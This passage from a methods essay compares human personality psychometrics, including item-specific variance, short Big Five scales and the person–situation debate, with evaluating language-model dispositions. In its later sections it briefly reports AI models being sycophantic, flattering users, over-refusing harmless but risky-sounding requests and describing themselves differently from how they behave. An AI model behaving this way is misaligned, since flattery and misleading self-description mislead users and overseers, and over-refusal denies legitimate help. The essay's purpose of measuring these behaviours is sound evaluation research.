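| Heritability | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Items that ranked high in one study tended to rank high in the other. For example, the rank correlation between the German and Czech results for rater agreement on the item residuals was 0.59. Random error would not produce such a pattern, so two people with identical scores on all 30 facets can still differ in lasting ways, with one preferring loud music and the other roller-coasters.

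An agreement of 0.12 or 0.13 is low partly because passing error limits how high it could go. In the HEXACO example, an item does not share 0.54 of its variance with its facet, and 0.19 of its variance is both stable and specific to the item. Even if all of that stable specific part described the person accurately, two equally error-prone raters would agree on the residual at only about 0.35. A rough comparison between the two questionnaires therefore suggests that about a third of the stable specific part is visible to another person. The rest may be private, or it may come from how a rater reads the item.

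The residual method also leaves some of the shared trait behind, because it subtracts what a facet score predicts and facet scores contain error. Mõttus and colleagues fitted another model to the Estonian data that separates shared from specific variance without relying on facet scores, and average agreement on the specific part fell from 0.19 to 0.15. Jüri Allik, an author of the Estonian study, was more critical in a later paper, *Elusive specific variance* (Allik, Realo and de Vries, 2024), which described the effect of specific variance on the accuracy of personality judgments as marginal. *The effects of specific and common variance on test–retest and self-other correlations* (Allik, Henry and de Vries, 2026) replaced the residual method and reached a more favourable conclusion. Shared variance was nearly double the specific variance in facet scales and up to nine times as large in domain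 scales, but specific variance had much more influence on retest correlations and on agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them.

### Noise for the broad trait, signal for a narrow outcome

Specific variance can also help predict life outcomes. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, used data from 6,126 American adults who had completed the BFI-2, which has 60 items in 15 facets and five domains. They examined 53 self-reported life outcomes, from risky driving and heart disease to forgiveness and life satisfaction. For each outcome, they fitted prediction models on two-thirds of the people and tested them on the remaining third, over 100 random splits. Testing on separate people matters because 60 items can always fit a given sample better than five domain scores, even by chance, and such chance gains do not carry over to new people.

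| Predictors | Average share of outcome variance explained |
|---|---|
| 5 domains | 16.6% |
| 15 facets | 18.0% |
| 60 items | 20.9% |
| 60 items, with facets and domains removed | 20.0% |

Items predicted best for 51 of the 53 outcomes. The last row is the most surprising, because the items lost almost no predictive power after the researchers removed the traits that the questionnaire's designers meant to measure. Part of the 20.0% in that row is probably leftover trait variance. The BFI-2 has only four items per facet, with an average alpha of 0.68, so for any one item, the other three measure the facet with a reliability of about 0.61. Controlling for those three would leave nearly 40% of the facet's shared variance in the item, though controlling for the other 14 facets would remove some of that.

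Items also distinguished between outcomes better than domains did. Stewart and colleagues checked how well a model trained on one outcome predicted the others, relative to models trained on those outcomes. In one of the two surveys, this relative accuracy averaged 0.45 for domains and 0.31 for items. A prediction from domains is more likely to be a general forecast that things will go well or badly for someone.

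The link between impulsiveness and being overweight shows why both the broad and the narrow reading are useful. Mõttus and colleagues cite a finding that two items about overeating accounted for the whole correlation between the NEO's Impulsiveness facet and excess weight. A psychologist who wants to estimate general impulsiveness would treat a weakness for food as noise and add items about spending, temper and interrupting people until it averaged out. A doctor who wants to predict weight gain would lose her best information that way. Similarly, a poetry magazine choosing a chatbot to advise its contributors needs to know whether it overpraises verse.

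These predictions may be inflated because the same people rated their own personalities and reported their own outcomes. People who want to present themselves well may claim to be both organised and happy, which would make the two answers correlate even if neither is true. Stewart and colleagues tested for this by removing from every item a general tendency to give favourable answers. The average correlation between one domain and one outcome fell from 0.20 to 0.11, but the five domains together still explained 16.5% of outcome variance, so this tendency does not account for their joint predictive power. Removing it would not remove narrower influences on people's answers. For example, a person's own understanding of the word "energetic" could affect their answers on one personality item and one outcome, making the item look uniquely informative.

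Items and outcomes can also overlap in content. A statement about feeling full of energy will predict a measure of well-being that includes enthusiasm, but this reveals little about the causes of well-being. Many of the 53 outcomes were psychological states of this kind. Facets and items each explained more than 45% of the variance in existential well-being and forgiveness, but less than 3% in heart disease and substance abuse.

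An earlier study by Seeboth and Mõttus is less open to this criticism. It covered more than 8,000 people in Britain and 40 outcomes, such as income and internet use, most of them measured five years after the personality test. None of the outcomes directly matched an item. Associations were about 30% stronger for the 50 items than for the domains, and items did better for 37 of the 40 outcomes. However, the study had no facet scores, so some of the gain may have come from facets. In the six-country study, item residuals linked to body mass index in one group also improved its prediction in another, although participants reported their own height and weight.

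Items don't always improve prediction. Replication Index's *Nuisances in personality and wellbeing research* (2024) proposes that nuances should have to predict life satisfaction beyond what facets already predict, just as facets once had to add to what the broad traits predicted. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that in an earlier study items did not significantly improve the prediction of life satisfaction, and suggest that many nuances may each contribute too little to detect. That could be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute with small samples.

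### What people do in staged situations

A questionnaire item asks a person to summarise her behaviour. When she says that she plans trips carefully, she is averaging over many trips. An AI probe usually records one response to one situation, so the most comparable human evidence comes from studies in which psychologists observed people's behaviour directly.

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they secretly recorded the children's answers, then handed the papers back with a key for the children to mark their own work. Changed answers were evidence of cheating. Other tests let children pocket coins from a puzzle or report their own scores in athletic contests. Correlations between different tests averaged only a little over 0.20. A child who altered answers in class was only slightly more likely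 than others to take the coins, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty consisted largely of specific habits.

Their finding concerns how children ranked, not changes in the overall amount of cheating. Time's *Cheater Children* describes May's tests on 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, where 3% cheated even under close watch and pupils passed notes when the teachers left. If a teacher's absence tempted every child equally, the ranking would stay the same. Correlations between tests fall only when different situations tempt different children. Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty data in 1963 and saw evidence of a modest general tendency alongside the specific ones.

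In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel used low correlations like these to challenge broad traits more generally. He argued that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between questionnaire scores and behaviour, rarely exceeded about 0.30, which leaves 91% of the variance unexplained. He concluded that people behaved so differently from one situation to the next that broad traits were of little use for predicting what they would do. The resulting dispute became known as the person–situation debate.

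Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists were expecting too much of single observations. In his studies, people's feelings and behaviour on one day typically correlated below 0.30 with those on another. When he averaged over many days, the correlations often exceeded 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a rise of this size, from 0.25 between single days to 0.82 between averages of fourteen days. Mischel's low correlations might therefore reflect the shortness of the tests more than inconsistency in people's behaviour.

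But averaging over days removes passing error while keeping what is specific to each situation, just as repeated runs of one AI item keep what is specific to that item. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* separates *stability*, the correlation between two periods, from *consistency*, the correlation between two situations. Suppose a student is always early for lectures and always late with essays. Fourteen days of records would show both habits very reliably, but their stability would not show whether she is conscientious in general.

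In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake tested this distinction with college students and 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as punctuality and keeping notes in order. After averaging over repeated observations, they found that measurements of the same behaviour at different times correlated at about 0.65, but measurements of different behaviours correlated at only about 0.13. Splitting the variance as for the questionnaire items above gives a shared part of 0.13, a specific part of 0.52 and an error of 0.35. The specific part is four times as large as the shared part, whereas in the HEXACO items it is less than half as large. Much of this contrast is expected because questionnaire designers choose items that correlate with each other, while Mischel and Peake chose behaviours that students themselves considered relevant to conscientiousness.

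Epstein and Edward O'Brien replied in 1985 that researchers should also average over situations. The arithmetic partly supports them. With an average correlation of 0.13, a total over all 19 behaviours would have a reliability of 0.74, which is respectable for a measure of general conscientiousness. Reaching 0.80 would take 27 behaviours. But the same figures support Mischel on predicting a single behaviour. The average of 18 behaviours would correlate with the nineteenth at only about 0.31, close to the limit he described in 1968, and even an unlimited number would raise this only to 0.36. Past records of the nineteenth behaviour would correlate with it at about 0.65.

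## What very short personality scales lose and keep

Mischel and Peake observed many kinds of conscientious behaviour, but many surveys measure conscientiousness with only two statements. Survey designers face much the same problem as an evaluator with a fixed number of calls, because people will answer only so many questions and some must cover other topics. Shortening questionnaires has become a field in itself. Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011), in *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research*, searched a psychology database for "short form" in 2008 and found 5,101 references.

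The most thoroughly studied very short personality scales measure the *Big Five*, the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness to experience. Because long Big Five questionnaires exist, psychologists can check what a short one misses.

### How the short questionnaires differ

The 240-item NEO takes about 45 minutes, and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) about five. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003), in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, designed the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) for researchers who would otherwise have no room to measure personality at all. It has two items per trait, one for each end of the trait. For extraversion, people rate from 1 to 7 how well "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet" describe them. The researcher reverses the second rating,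 so a 2 becomes a 6, and averages the two. Someone who answers 5 and 2 therefore scores 5.5.

Among 1,813 students, the TIPI's correlations with the BFI ranged from 0.65 for openness to 0.87 for extraversion and averaged 0.77. Two much longer questionnaires had similar average correlations with the BFI in another sample, 0.73 for one with twelve items per trait and 0.81 for one with a hundred adjectives. Gosling and colleagues also retested 180 of the students after six weeks and judged the TIPI's retest reliability adequate.

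Other designers shortened existing questionnaires. The BFI-10 keeps two of the BFI's items for each trait. Christopher Soto and Oliver John shortened the BFI's successor, the BFI-2, from twelve items per trait to six in the BFI-2-S and three in the BFI-2-XS. The BFI-2-S can still give rough scores for each trait's three facets. German versions of both short forms had high retest stability. The Mini-IPIP has four items per trait, taken from a 50-item questionnaire.

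*Measuring single constructs by single items* (Konstabel, Lönnqvist and colleagues, 2017) describes the Short Five and its shorter version, the XS5. The Short Five has two items for each of the NEO's 30 facets, one for the high end and one for the low. Each item is written to match the experts' whole definition of the facet. The low-end item for warmth, for example, mentions both disliking company and seeming cold and distant. The XS5 keeps one of the two items for each facet, which leaves six per trait.

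The table gives the range of internal consistency across traits for three of these questionnaires. The last column shows the average inter-item correlation that would produce each figure under the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Questionnaire | Items per trait | Internal consistency | Inter-item correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-10, German pupils | 2 (3 for agreeableness) | 0.33–0.62 | 0.20–0.45 |
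| Mini-IPIP | 4 | 0.69–0.81 | 0.36–0.52 |
| XS5 | 6 | 0.51–0.75 | 0.15–0.33 |

The XS5 has more items per trait than the Mini-IPIP but is less consistent. Much of the difference probably comes from how the designers chose the items. According to *Balanced and positively worded personality short-forms* (Martínez-Molina and Arias, 2018), the Mini-IPIP's designers wanted each item to be a nearly pure indicator of its trait. The XS5's designers wanted every facet to have an item, and facets of the same trait are often only loosely related.

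### Stable scores from items that disagree

The BFI-10 figures come from Johannsen, Brandt and colleagues (2025), who used the questionnaire with 5,470 German pupils in *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?* They report *split-half reliability*, which is usually the correlation between two halves of a scale, adjusted upwards to account for the full scale's length. In a two-item scale, each half is a single item. Values ranged from 0.33, for neuroticism in seventh grade, to 0.62, for extraversion in ninth grade. They attribute the low values to measuring such broad traits with so few items, but still consider the BFI-10's retest reliability sufficient, citing earlier German research.

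Low split-half reliability and adequate retest reliability can go together because only retest reliability counts item-specific variance as real. Suppose that 0.20 of the variance of each item is shared with the other item, 0.45 is stable but specific to the item, and 0.35 is passing error. These shares give each item a retest correlation of 0.65, the median for single items in the HEXACO-100. For the average of two items,

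split-half reliability = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80/2) = 0.33

retest reliability = (0.20 + 0.45/2) / (0.20 + 0.80/2) = 0.71

If the shared part were 0.45 and the specific part 0.20, split-half reliability would rise to 0.62, but retest reliability would rise only to 0.76. The whole range found among the German pupils is therefore compatible with nearly constant retest values.

*Acquiescence*, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content, can also lower the correlation between a trait's two items. For most traits, one of the BFI-10's two items is reversed, so a pupil who agrees with nearly everything will describe himself as both outgoing and reserved. Averaging the items largely cancels the effect on the trait score, but the correlation is still lower. Consistency can also change when the items stay the same. For extraversion, it rose from 0.40 to 0.62 between seventh and ninth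 grade.

*Can't We Make It Any Shorter?* argues that the usual estimates of reliability are not always suitable for scales with very few items. The XS5 data support this. Its agreeableness scale had an average internal consistency of 0.51. If that were its true reliability, and errors were independent, its correlation with any other measure could not exceed √0.51, or about 0.71. Yet its average correlation with the agreeableness scales of 240-item questionnaires was 0.75, probably because the long scales cover the same facets. The XS5's trust item shares something with the long questionnaires' trust items that it does not share with the XS5's modesty item. Internal consistency counts this shared part as error, even though it raises the short scale's correlation with the long ones.

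Retest reliability has the opposite weakness, because it could be just as high for a scale that measures something much narrower than the trait. People's answers to the HEXACO statement about finding philosophy boring are very stable, but that statement alone doesn't cover openness to experience. A very short scale therefore needs evidence that it covers the trait and that its scores are stable.

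Designers of very short scales deliberately choose dissimilar items. If a trait has six facets and the scale allows it only two items, choosing synonyms would leave more of the trait unmeasured. When Gosling and colleagues wrote a five-item predecessor of the TIPI, they looked for words that spanned each trait's facets and both of its ends, and tried to avoid redundancy. NovoPsych, a provider of psychological tests, attributes the TIPI's low inter-item correlations to the same priority.

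### The attenuation paradox

Making a scale's items more alike raises its reliability but can make it worse at predicting outcomes. Jane Loevinger discussed this effect, called the attenuation paradox, in a 1954 paper. It is a paradox because unreliability shrinks correlations, so a more reliable scale would be expected to predict better.

Let r be the average correlation between a single item and an outcome, and ρ the average inter-item correlation. For the sum of n items,

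correlation with the outcome = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A larger ρ increases the denominator, so if r stays the same, the sum predicts the outcome less well, because similar items repeat the same information about it. But if a designer raises ρ by removing ambiguous wording, each item contains less noise and r rises too. The table shows both cases for a four-item scale. In the third column, r is fixed at 0.20. In the fourth, the outcome depends only on what the items share, and has a true correlation of 0.50 with it.

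| Inter-item correlation | Internal consistency | Correlation with outcome, r fixed | Correlation with outcome, only the shared part matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Whether the paradox appears therefore depends on what the designer removes. Noise is worth removing, but the specific part of an item may be relevant to the outcome. Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, argues that conscientiousness predicts longevity because it takes in many of the separate mechanisms that affect how long people live. If conscientious people both drive carefully and take their medicine on time, four items about careful driving would be more consistent than a mixture of items about both habits, but they would not measure whether people take their medicine.

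The Mini-IPIP has a mild form of this problem. Martínez-Molina and Arias point out two pairs of items with very similar wording, one about abstract ideas and the other about feeling what others feel. In each pair, the answers agreed more closely than the shared trait could explain. If the two openness items about abstract ideas correlated at 0.60 and the scale's other five pairs at 0.31, the scale's internal consistency would be 0.69, the published average. If all six pairs correlated at 0.31, it would be 0.64, so the difference would come from asking almost the same question twice.

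Correcting for acquiescence in the XS5 also raised consistency without improving validity. Konstabel and colleagues subtracted each person's general tendency to agree from every answer. This raised the internal consistency of agreeableness from 0.51 to 0.57 and that of conscientiousness from 0.65 to 0.70. The corrected scores did not predict emotions and behaviour any better or agree more closely with ratings by acquaintances, and their correlations with the long questionnaires fell slightly.

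### What shortening costs in prediction

A scale with fewer items predicts less well, even if the items are well chosen. The table applies the formula to a trait whose items correlate at 0.25, close to the XS5's average. It assumes that the twelve-item scale correlates at 0.30 with an outcome such as job performance, and that shorter scales keep items of average quality.

| Items per trait | Reliability | Correlation with outcome |
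|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Halving the scale from twelve items to six only slightly reduces the share of the outcome's variance that the trait explains. Cutting it from twelve items to one reduces that share from 9% to under 3%, but adding a second item recovers a good part of the loss. Marcus Credé and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012, using samples of 437 employees and 355 students. They showed that very short measures, especially single items, can make researchers substantially underestimate how much personality matters for behaviour. They argued that even slightly longer measures can improve validity considerably with little inconvenience.

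Credé and colleagues also warned of false discoveries, because a new concept can wrongly look important when an existing trait is poorly measured. Suppose that conscientiousness has a true correlation of 0.50 with job performance, and that a psychologist proposes a new trait, "perseverance", which correlates at 0.70 with conscientiousness but predicts nothing about performance beyond what conscientiousness does. Perseverance will then correlate with performance at 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35. If the psychologist measured conscientiousness perfectly and controlled for it, that correlation would fall to zero. With the twelve-item scale in the table it falls to 0.10, and with the single item only to 0.29, even if perseverance is measured without error. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by measuring honesty with two items when testing whether a new dimension adds anything beyond honesty.

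Several comparisons have found smaller losses than the formula predicts. Konstabel and colleagues found no important differences between the XS5, the Short Five and the 240-item questionnaires in predicting emotional experience and self-reported behaviour. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because the formula predicts a drop only from 0.30 to 0.27 with six items per trait, and just 116 people supplied the data on behaviour. More surprisingly, Carlo Chiorri and colleagues found that a revised Italian version of the TIPI had correlations with measures such as self-esteem and optimism that did not differ from those of the BFI, which has at least four times as many items.

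One explanation is that short scales often contain better items than long ones, whereas the formula assumes items of equal quality. Gosling and colleagues cite work by Matthias Burisch in which people's own answers on a nine-item depression scale correlated at 0.54 with ratings by people who knew them, compared with 0.51 for the full 50-item scale. If all the items had been equally good, the long scale would have done better, so the 41 extra items were probably weaker on average. Counting items can also exaggerate how much time a shorter questionnaire saves. In *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)*, Gosling notes that a five-item questionnaire takes about as long as the ten-item ones because its items are longer and more complex.

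### Ranking people and judging them against a standard

*Does the Length of a Questionnaire Matter?* compares scales of different lengths from the NEO and BFI families. A classical analysis indicated that longer scales are generally more reliable. A second analysis used *generalizability theory*, which splits score variance into separate sources, as the five-term model for AI scores does. The sources' contributions varied with scale length, and reliability depended on whether the scores were used for relative or absolute decisions.

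A relative decision ranks people, while an absolute decision compares each person with a fixed standard. If an employer accepts anyone who scores above 4 out of 5 on conscientiousness, and the scale happens to contain two statements that almost everybody endorses, nearly all applicants will pass. As with AI items, this effect cancels out in a ranking but not in a comparison with a fixed standard. If the items in the last table also differed in how readily people endorse them, with a variance of 0.20 on the same scale, the reliability of two items would be 0.40 for ranking and 0.34 for comparison with a fixed standard. For twelve items, it would be 0.80 and 0.76. According to the study, designers who look only at reliability and length can go wrong.

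### When a short form contains its parent's items

Designers often justify a short scale by reporting its correlation with the long one. This correlation is inflated when both scores come from the same set of answers, because the long score then includes every chance error in the short one.

A short form's score can correlate with the full scale's score even when the items measure no common trait, because the full score includes the short form's items. If the answers to all eight items on a scale are unrelated to one another, the score from any two of them will still have a correlation of 0.50 with the eight-item score. A short form with half of the full scale's items, also with unrelated answers, would reach 0.71.

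With real items, only part of the correlation is spurious. If the eight items correlate with each other at 0.25, the two-item score will correlate at 0.74 with the full scale from the same sitting. If people answer the two items on one day and the full scale on another, and each item has a retest correlation of 0.65, the correlation between the two scores drops to 0.65. The two-item score would correlate at 0.54 with a scale of eight different items of the same quality. This last correlation is the best guide to how well two items represent the trait in general.

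The BFI-10, the BFI-2 short forms and the Mini-IPIP share items with their parents, so this inflation can affect them. The XS5 has different items from the NEO, which makes its correlations of 0.74 to 0.84 with the long questionnaires more impressive. Konstabel and colleagues chose the items partly for those correlations, and mostly in the same samples, so chance probably raised them a little. But the possible gain was limited because requiring three high-end and three low-end items left only 20 combinations for each trait. Although the TIPI was not cut from the BFI, its five-item predecessor borrowed some adjectives from the BFI, and shared wording can also raise a correlation. In Gosling's unpublished comparison, which avoids most of these problems, the TIPI, the BFI-10 and the five-item questionnaire mentioned above agreed about equally well with a NEO that people took several weeks later.

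### Too few items or the wrong ones

Gosling and colleagues' studies nearly separate the two kinds of loss. In a pilot study, they used the name of each trait as a single item, such as "conscientious" or "agreeable, warm". For the five-item questionnaire, they replaced these labels with longer items that each listed about eight descriptions. The TIPI then used two shorter items per trait. The table shows how each version's self-ratings correlated with the BFI.

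| Trait | One label | One long item | Two short items (TIPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Agreeableness | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Openness | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The label "conscientious" failed because many students did not know what psychologists mean by it. When people familiar with the Big Five used the same label to rate their peers, the correlation was 0.81. Rewriting the item as "dependable, organized", with further descriptions, raised the students' correlation by 0.43 without adding an item. The longer wording made little difference to the other traits, and the correlations for agreeableness and openness fell slightly. Going from one item to two, by contrast, raised the correlation for every trait, by between 0.07 and 0.17. Different students took each version and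 the wording also changed, so the small differences are uncertain.

Careful writing cannot fully make up for having few items. The XS5's single items had an average correlation of only 0.61 with the long questionnaires' facet scales, and Konstabel and colleagues recommend the full Short Five to anyone who needs facet scores. Six items, one per facet, can support one broad score, but each facet score depends on a single answer, which a misreading or passing mood can distort.

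Large samples can make up for some of the random error. Johannsen and colleagues used statistical models that estimate how traits are related after allowing for the unreliability of the items. With thousands of pupils, such models can recover relations that two-item scores would obscure, but they do not make any one pupil's score more precise, and they cannot restore a facet that no item covers. A few dozen AI models are too few for this kind of correction to work well, and an evaluator comparing them usually needs a usable score for each one.

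## Whether probes of language models behave like personality items

The evidence from people seems to warn against scoring a model's honesty or sycophancy from four or five probes. The warning rests on an argument by analogy:

1. In people, one item reflects mostly its own peculiarities and only a little of the broad trait.
2. A probe put to a language model is an item in the same sense.
3. Relative to their reactions to particular items, models differ from one another in broad dispositions no more than people do.
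4. A few probes will therefore rank models poorly on a broad disposition.

The claim about people holds for only some measures. In the HEXACO questionnaire, the stable part specific to an item was less than half as large as the shared part. In Mischel and Peake's observations of students, it was four times as large as the shared part. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four items have a reliability of 0.77 for the questionnaire and 0.37 for the observations. A probe that records a model's response to one situation is more like an observation of a student than like a questionnaire item, so 0.37 is the closer comparison.

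But companies train models towards general dispositions such as helpfulness, and nobody trained those students to behave the same way everywhere, so a model could be more consistent across situations than a student. Training can also target one situation at a time. If a developer uses examples about poems to correct a model that overpraises them, the model may still flatter people about their business plans. Only data from models can show which effect is stronger.

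### Models as test-takers

Models are better subjects than people in one respect, because they can be retested without remembering their earlier answers. A person who retakes a questionnaire after two weeks may remember her first answers and repeat them, which makes her look more consistent than she is. An evaluator can run an item on a model twenty times, each in a new conversation, then average out the random variation in its answers and measure item-specific variance directly.

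There are far fewer language models to test than people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave a questionnaire 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. This is a large sample for the field, but with 25 test-takers a correlation has to reach about 0.40 before it differs significantly from zero. Some of the models are also closely related and have similar training. Based on the models' answers, the items fell into five groups, one of them about verbosity. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity group's similarity to the original was only 0.61, on an index where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

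The models may also differ too little to rank. All 25 rejected a deferential description of themselves, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale. The standard deviation for deference was 0.32, about half the 0.66 for responsiveness. If a short scale measured responsiveness with a reliability of 0.80, a deference scale with the same error would have a reliability of only 0.48, even if its items were no more idiosyncratic.

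It isn't clear what counts as one test-taker. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treat each model as an individual. They do not report Cronbach's alpha, because it requires a proper sample of individuals and nobody knows how to draw one from language models. They note that an earlier personality study created its sample by adding random character descriptions to the prompt. Such characters widen the spread of scores, so a test might reliably distinguish a model playing a hermit from the same model playing a socialite, yet fail to distinguish two models that aren't playing characters.

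### When items agree for the wrong reason

Even a high inter-item correlation can mislead, because models' answers can correlate for reasons unrelated to the disposition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) examines *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of a rating scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item is about. Acquiescence is the best-known form in people.

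Their method uses pairs such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first, a forward-keyed item, and disagrees with the second, which is reverse-keyed. A respondent with a bias towards high numbers agrees with both. For each respondent, the researchers averaged the raw answers to the forward items and, separately, the raw answers to the reversed ones. The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while response bias pushes them in the same direction. Across respondents, therefore,

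covariance of the two averages = variance of response bias − variance of the trait

When there are enough items for chance to matter little, response bias accounts for a share of (1 + r)/2 of the lasting differences between respondents, where r is the correlation between the two averages.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using answers from 56 models and 20,993 people. For people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences. For models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81–90%. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them still left correlations of +0.55 to +0.74. The ten commercial models were less biased than the 46 open-weight ones. The commercial models' bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness,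 and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

The researchers then compared 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. When all or nearly all of a scale's items were forward-keyed, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61. When about half were reverse-keyed, it was around zero. Choices between gambles showed the same pattern. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk.

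Some of the trait may remain despite the near-zero correlations, because response bias also distorts the coefficient. The table shows this for four items, assuming that the trait contributes 0.09 of the variance of each answer, response bias 0.52 and everything else 0.39. The inter-item correlation for forward items is then 0.61, with 15% of it due to the trait, in line with the findings for models.

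| Four items | Average inter-item correlation | Cronbach's alpha | Share of score variance due to the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forward | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Two forward, two reversed | −0.08 | −0.44 | 0.48 |

The balanced scale measures the trait far better despite its low alpha, because the bias cancels when the evaluator reverses half of the answers and averages. Pairs of items with opposite keys still correlate negatively, which lowers alpha. Meyer and colleagues found an alpha as low as −0.52 on one balanced task. With the variances assumed here, 18 balanced items would measure the trait with a reliability of 0.81. Part of the trait variance may reflect self-presentation, though, since a model that gives socially desirable answers will score as calm on both kinds of item.

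Most behavioural probes ask for free text, so a model can't favour particular points on a rating scale, but similar habits can still affect its score. If the user is wrong in every item of a sycophancy test, a model that always contradicts the user gets a perfect score. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* varies whether the user is right. For example, one user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and another claims that it is 6, and a model that always disagrees would fail the second item. Similarly, a model that refuses anything that sounds risky will look safe unless the test includes harmless requests that sound risky.

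### Descriptions of behaviour and behaviour itself

Much of the evidence on broad dispositions in models comes from questionnaires, so it matters whether a model's answers match its behaviour. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared the two for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote statements from human questionnaires as policies for giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people do the same.

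A language model wrote 16 situations for each of 155 statements, with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked every situation, which left 2,262, and ten others chose the action they preferred. In one situation, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked his savings or work schedule. All ten people would have him wait, whereas the answer from xAI's Grok 4 was to book. The researchers ran each situation 20 times on each of 25 models, and a judge model matched the free-text answers to the two actions.

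All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness, yet in situations that divided people, most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the middle of a rating scale has no natural equivalent in a set of situations. If the impulsive options had been less tempting, the same models might have chosen them less than half the time. Stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often did not predict which of them would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice. With so many situations and 20 answers to each, chance variation in the advice is unlikely to explain this.

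Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each with a practical task. They compared the wording of the models' reference letters for men and women, compared the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users moving to the same city, and asked the models for advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire answers were fairly consistent when the researchers rephrased the items, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on related questionnaires correlated as theory predicts. But scores on all three questionnaires failed to match behaviour in the paired tasks, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative.

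With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, and each questionnaire was used to predict only one kind of task. Even the average of 18 of Mischel and Peake's conscientious behaviours would correlate with a nineteenth at only about 0.31. A questionnaire could therefore measure a general tendency towards sexism and still be a poor predictor of sexism in reference letters, but this would not explain a strong negative correlation. The expected correlations between questionnaires are also ambiguous, since a model that tends to agree with statements would score high on both sexism and racism if most of the items were forward-keyed.

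### How much of the gap is unreliability?

Human questionnaires might fail simply because their items, such as those about going to parties, make little sense for a model. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. A hundred of these formed five scales, for responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. To compare these self-reports with behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each scale, and ran each five times per model, producing 2,500 responses. Then 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five characteristics.

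The self-reports barely matched the ratings. The last column shows the highest correlation we could expect on average, given the reliabilities Contreras estimated for both measures, if self-report and behaviour agreed perfectly.

| Scale | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
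| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The observed correlations average 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would have produced an observed average of about 0.65, and a true correlation of 0.50 would have produced about 0.33. The top of the interval corresponds to a true correlation of only 0.28.

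However, the reliabilities are probably too high for this purpose. Contreras estimated them by randomly dividing each model's ratings into two halves and correlating the halves across models. Two people's ratings of the same response could fall into different halves. A model's peculiar reaction to one request, or a chance turn in one response, would then raise the scores in both halves and count as reliable. People also rated only 7 to 19 responses from each model, so they could not have judged every model on all 20 requests. A model could look guarded because more of its rated responses were to risky requests.

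Another of the study's results suggests a lower bound on the reliability of the human ratings. Three judge models rated all 2,500 responses, except those from their own developers, and their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 on average. If the two sets of ratings have independent errors, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability of either one. On that assumption, the human ratings have a reliability of at least 0.51², or about 0.26, for these 20 requests, and it may be well above that. If it were only 0.26, a perfect correlation between self-report and behaviour would appear as about 0.51, and a true correlation of 0.50 as about 0.25.

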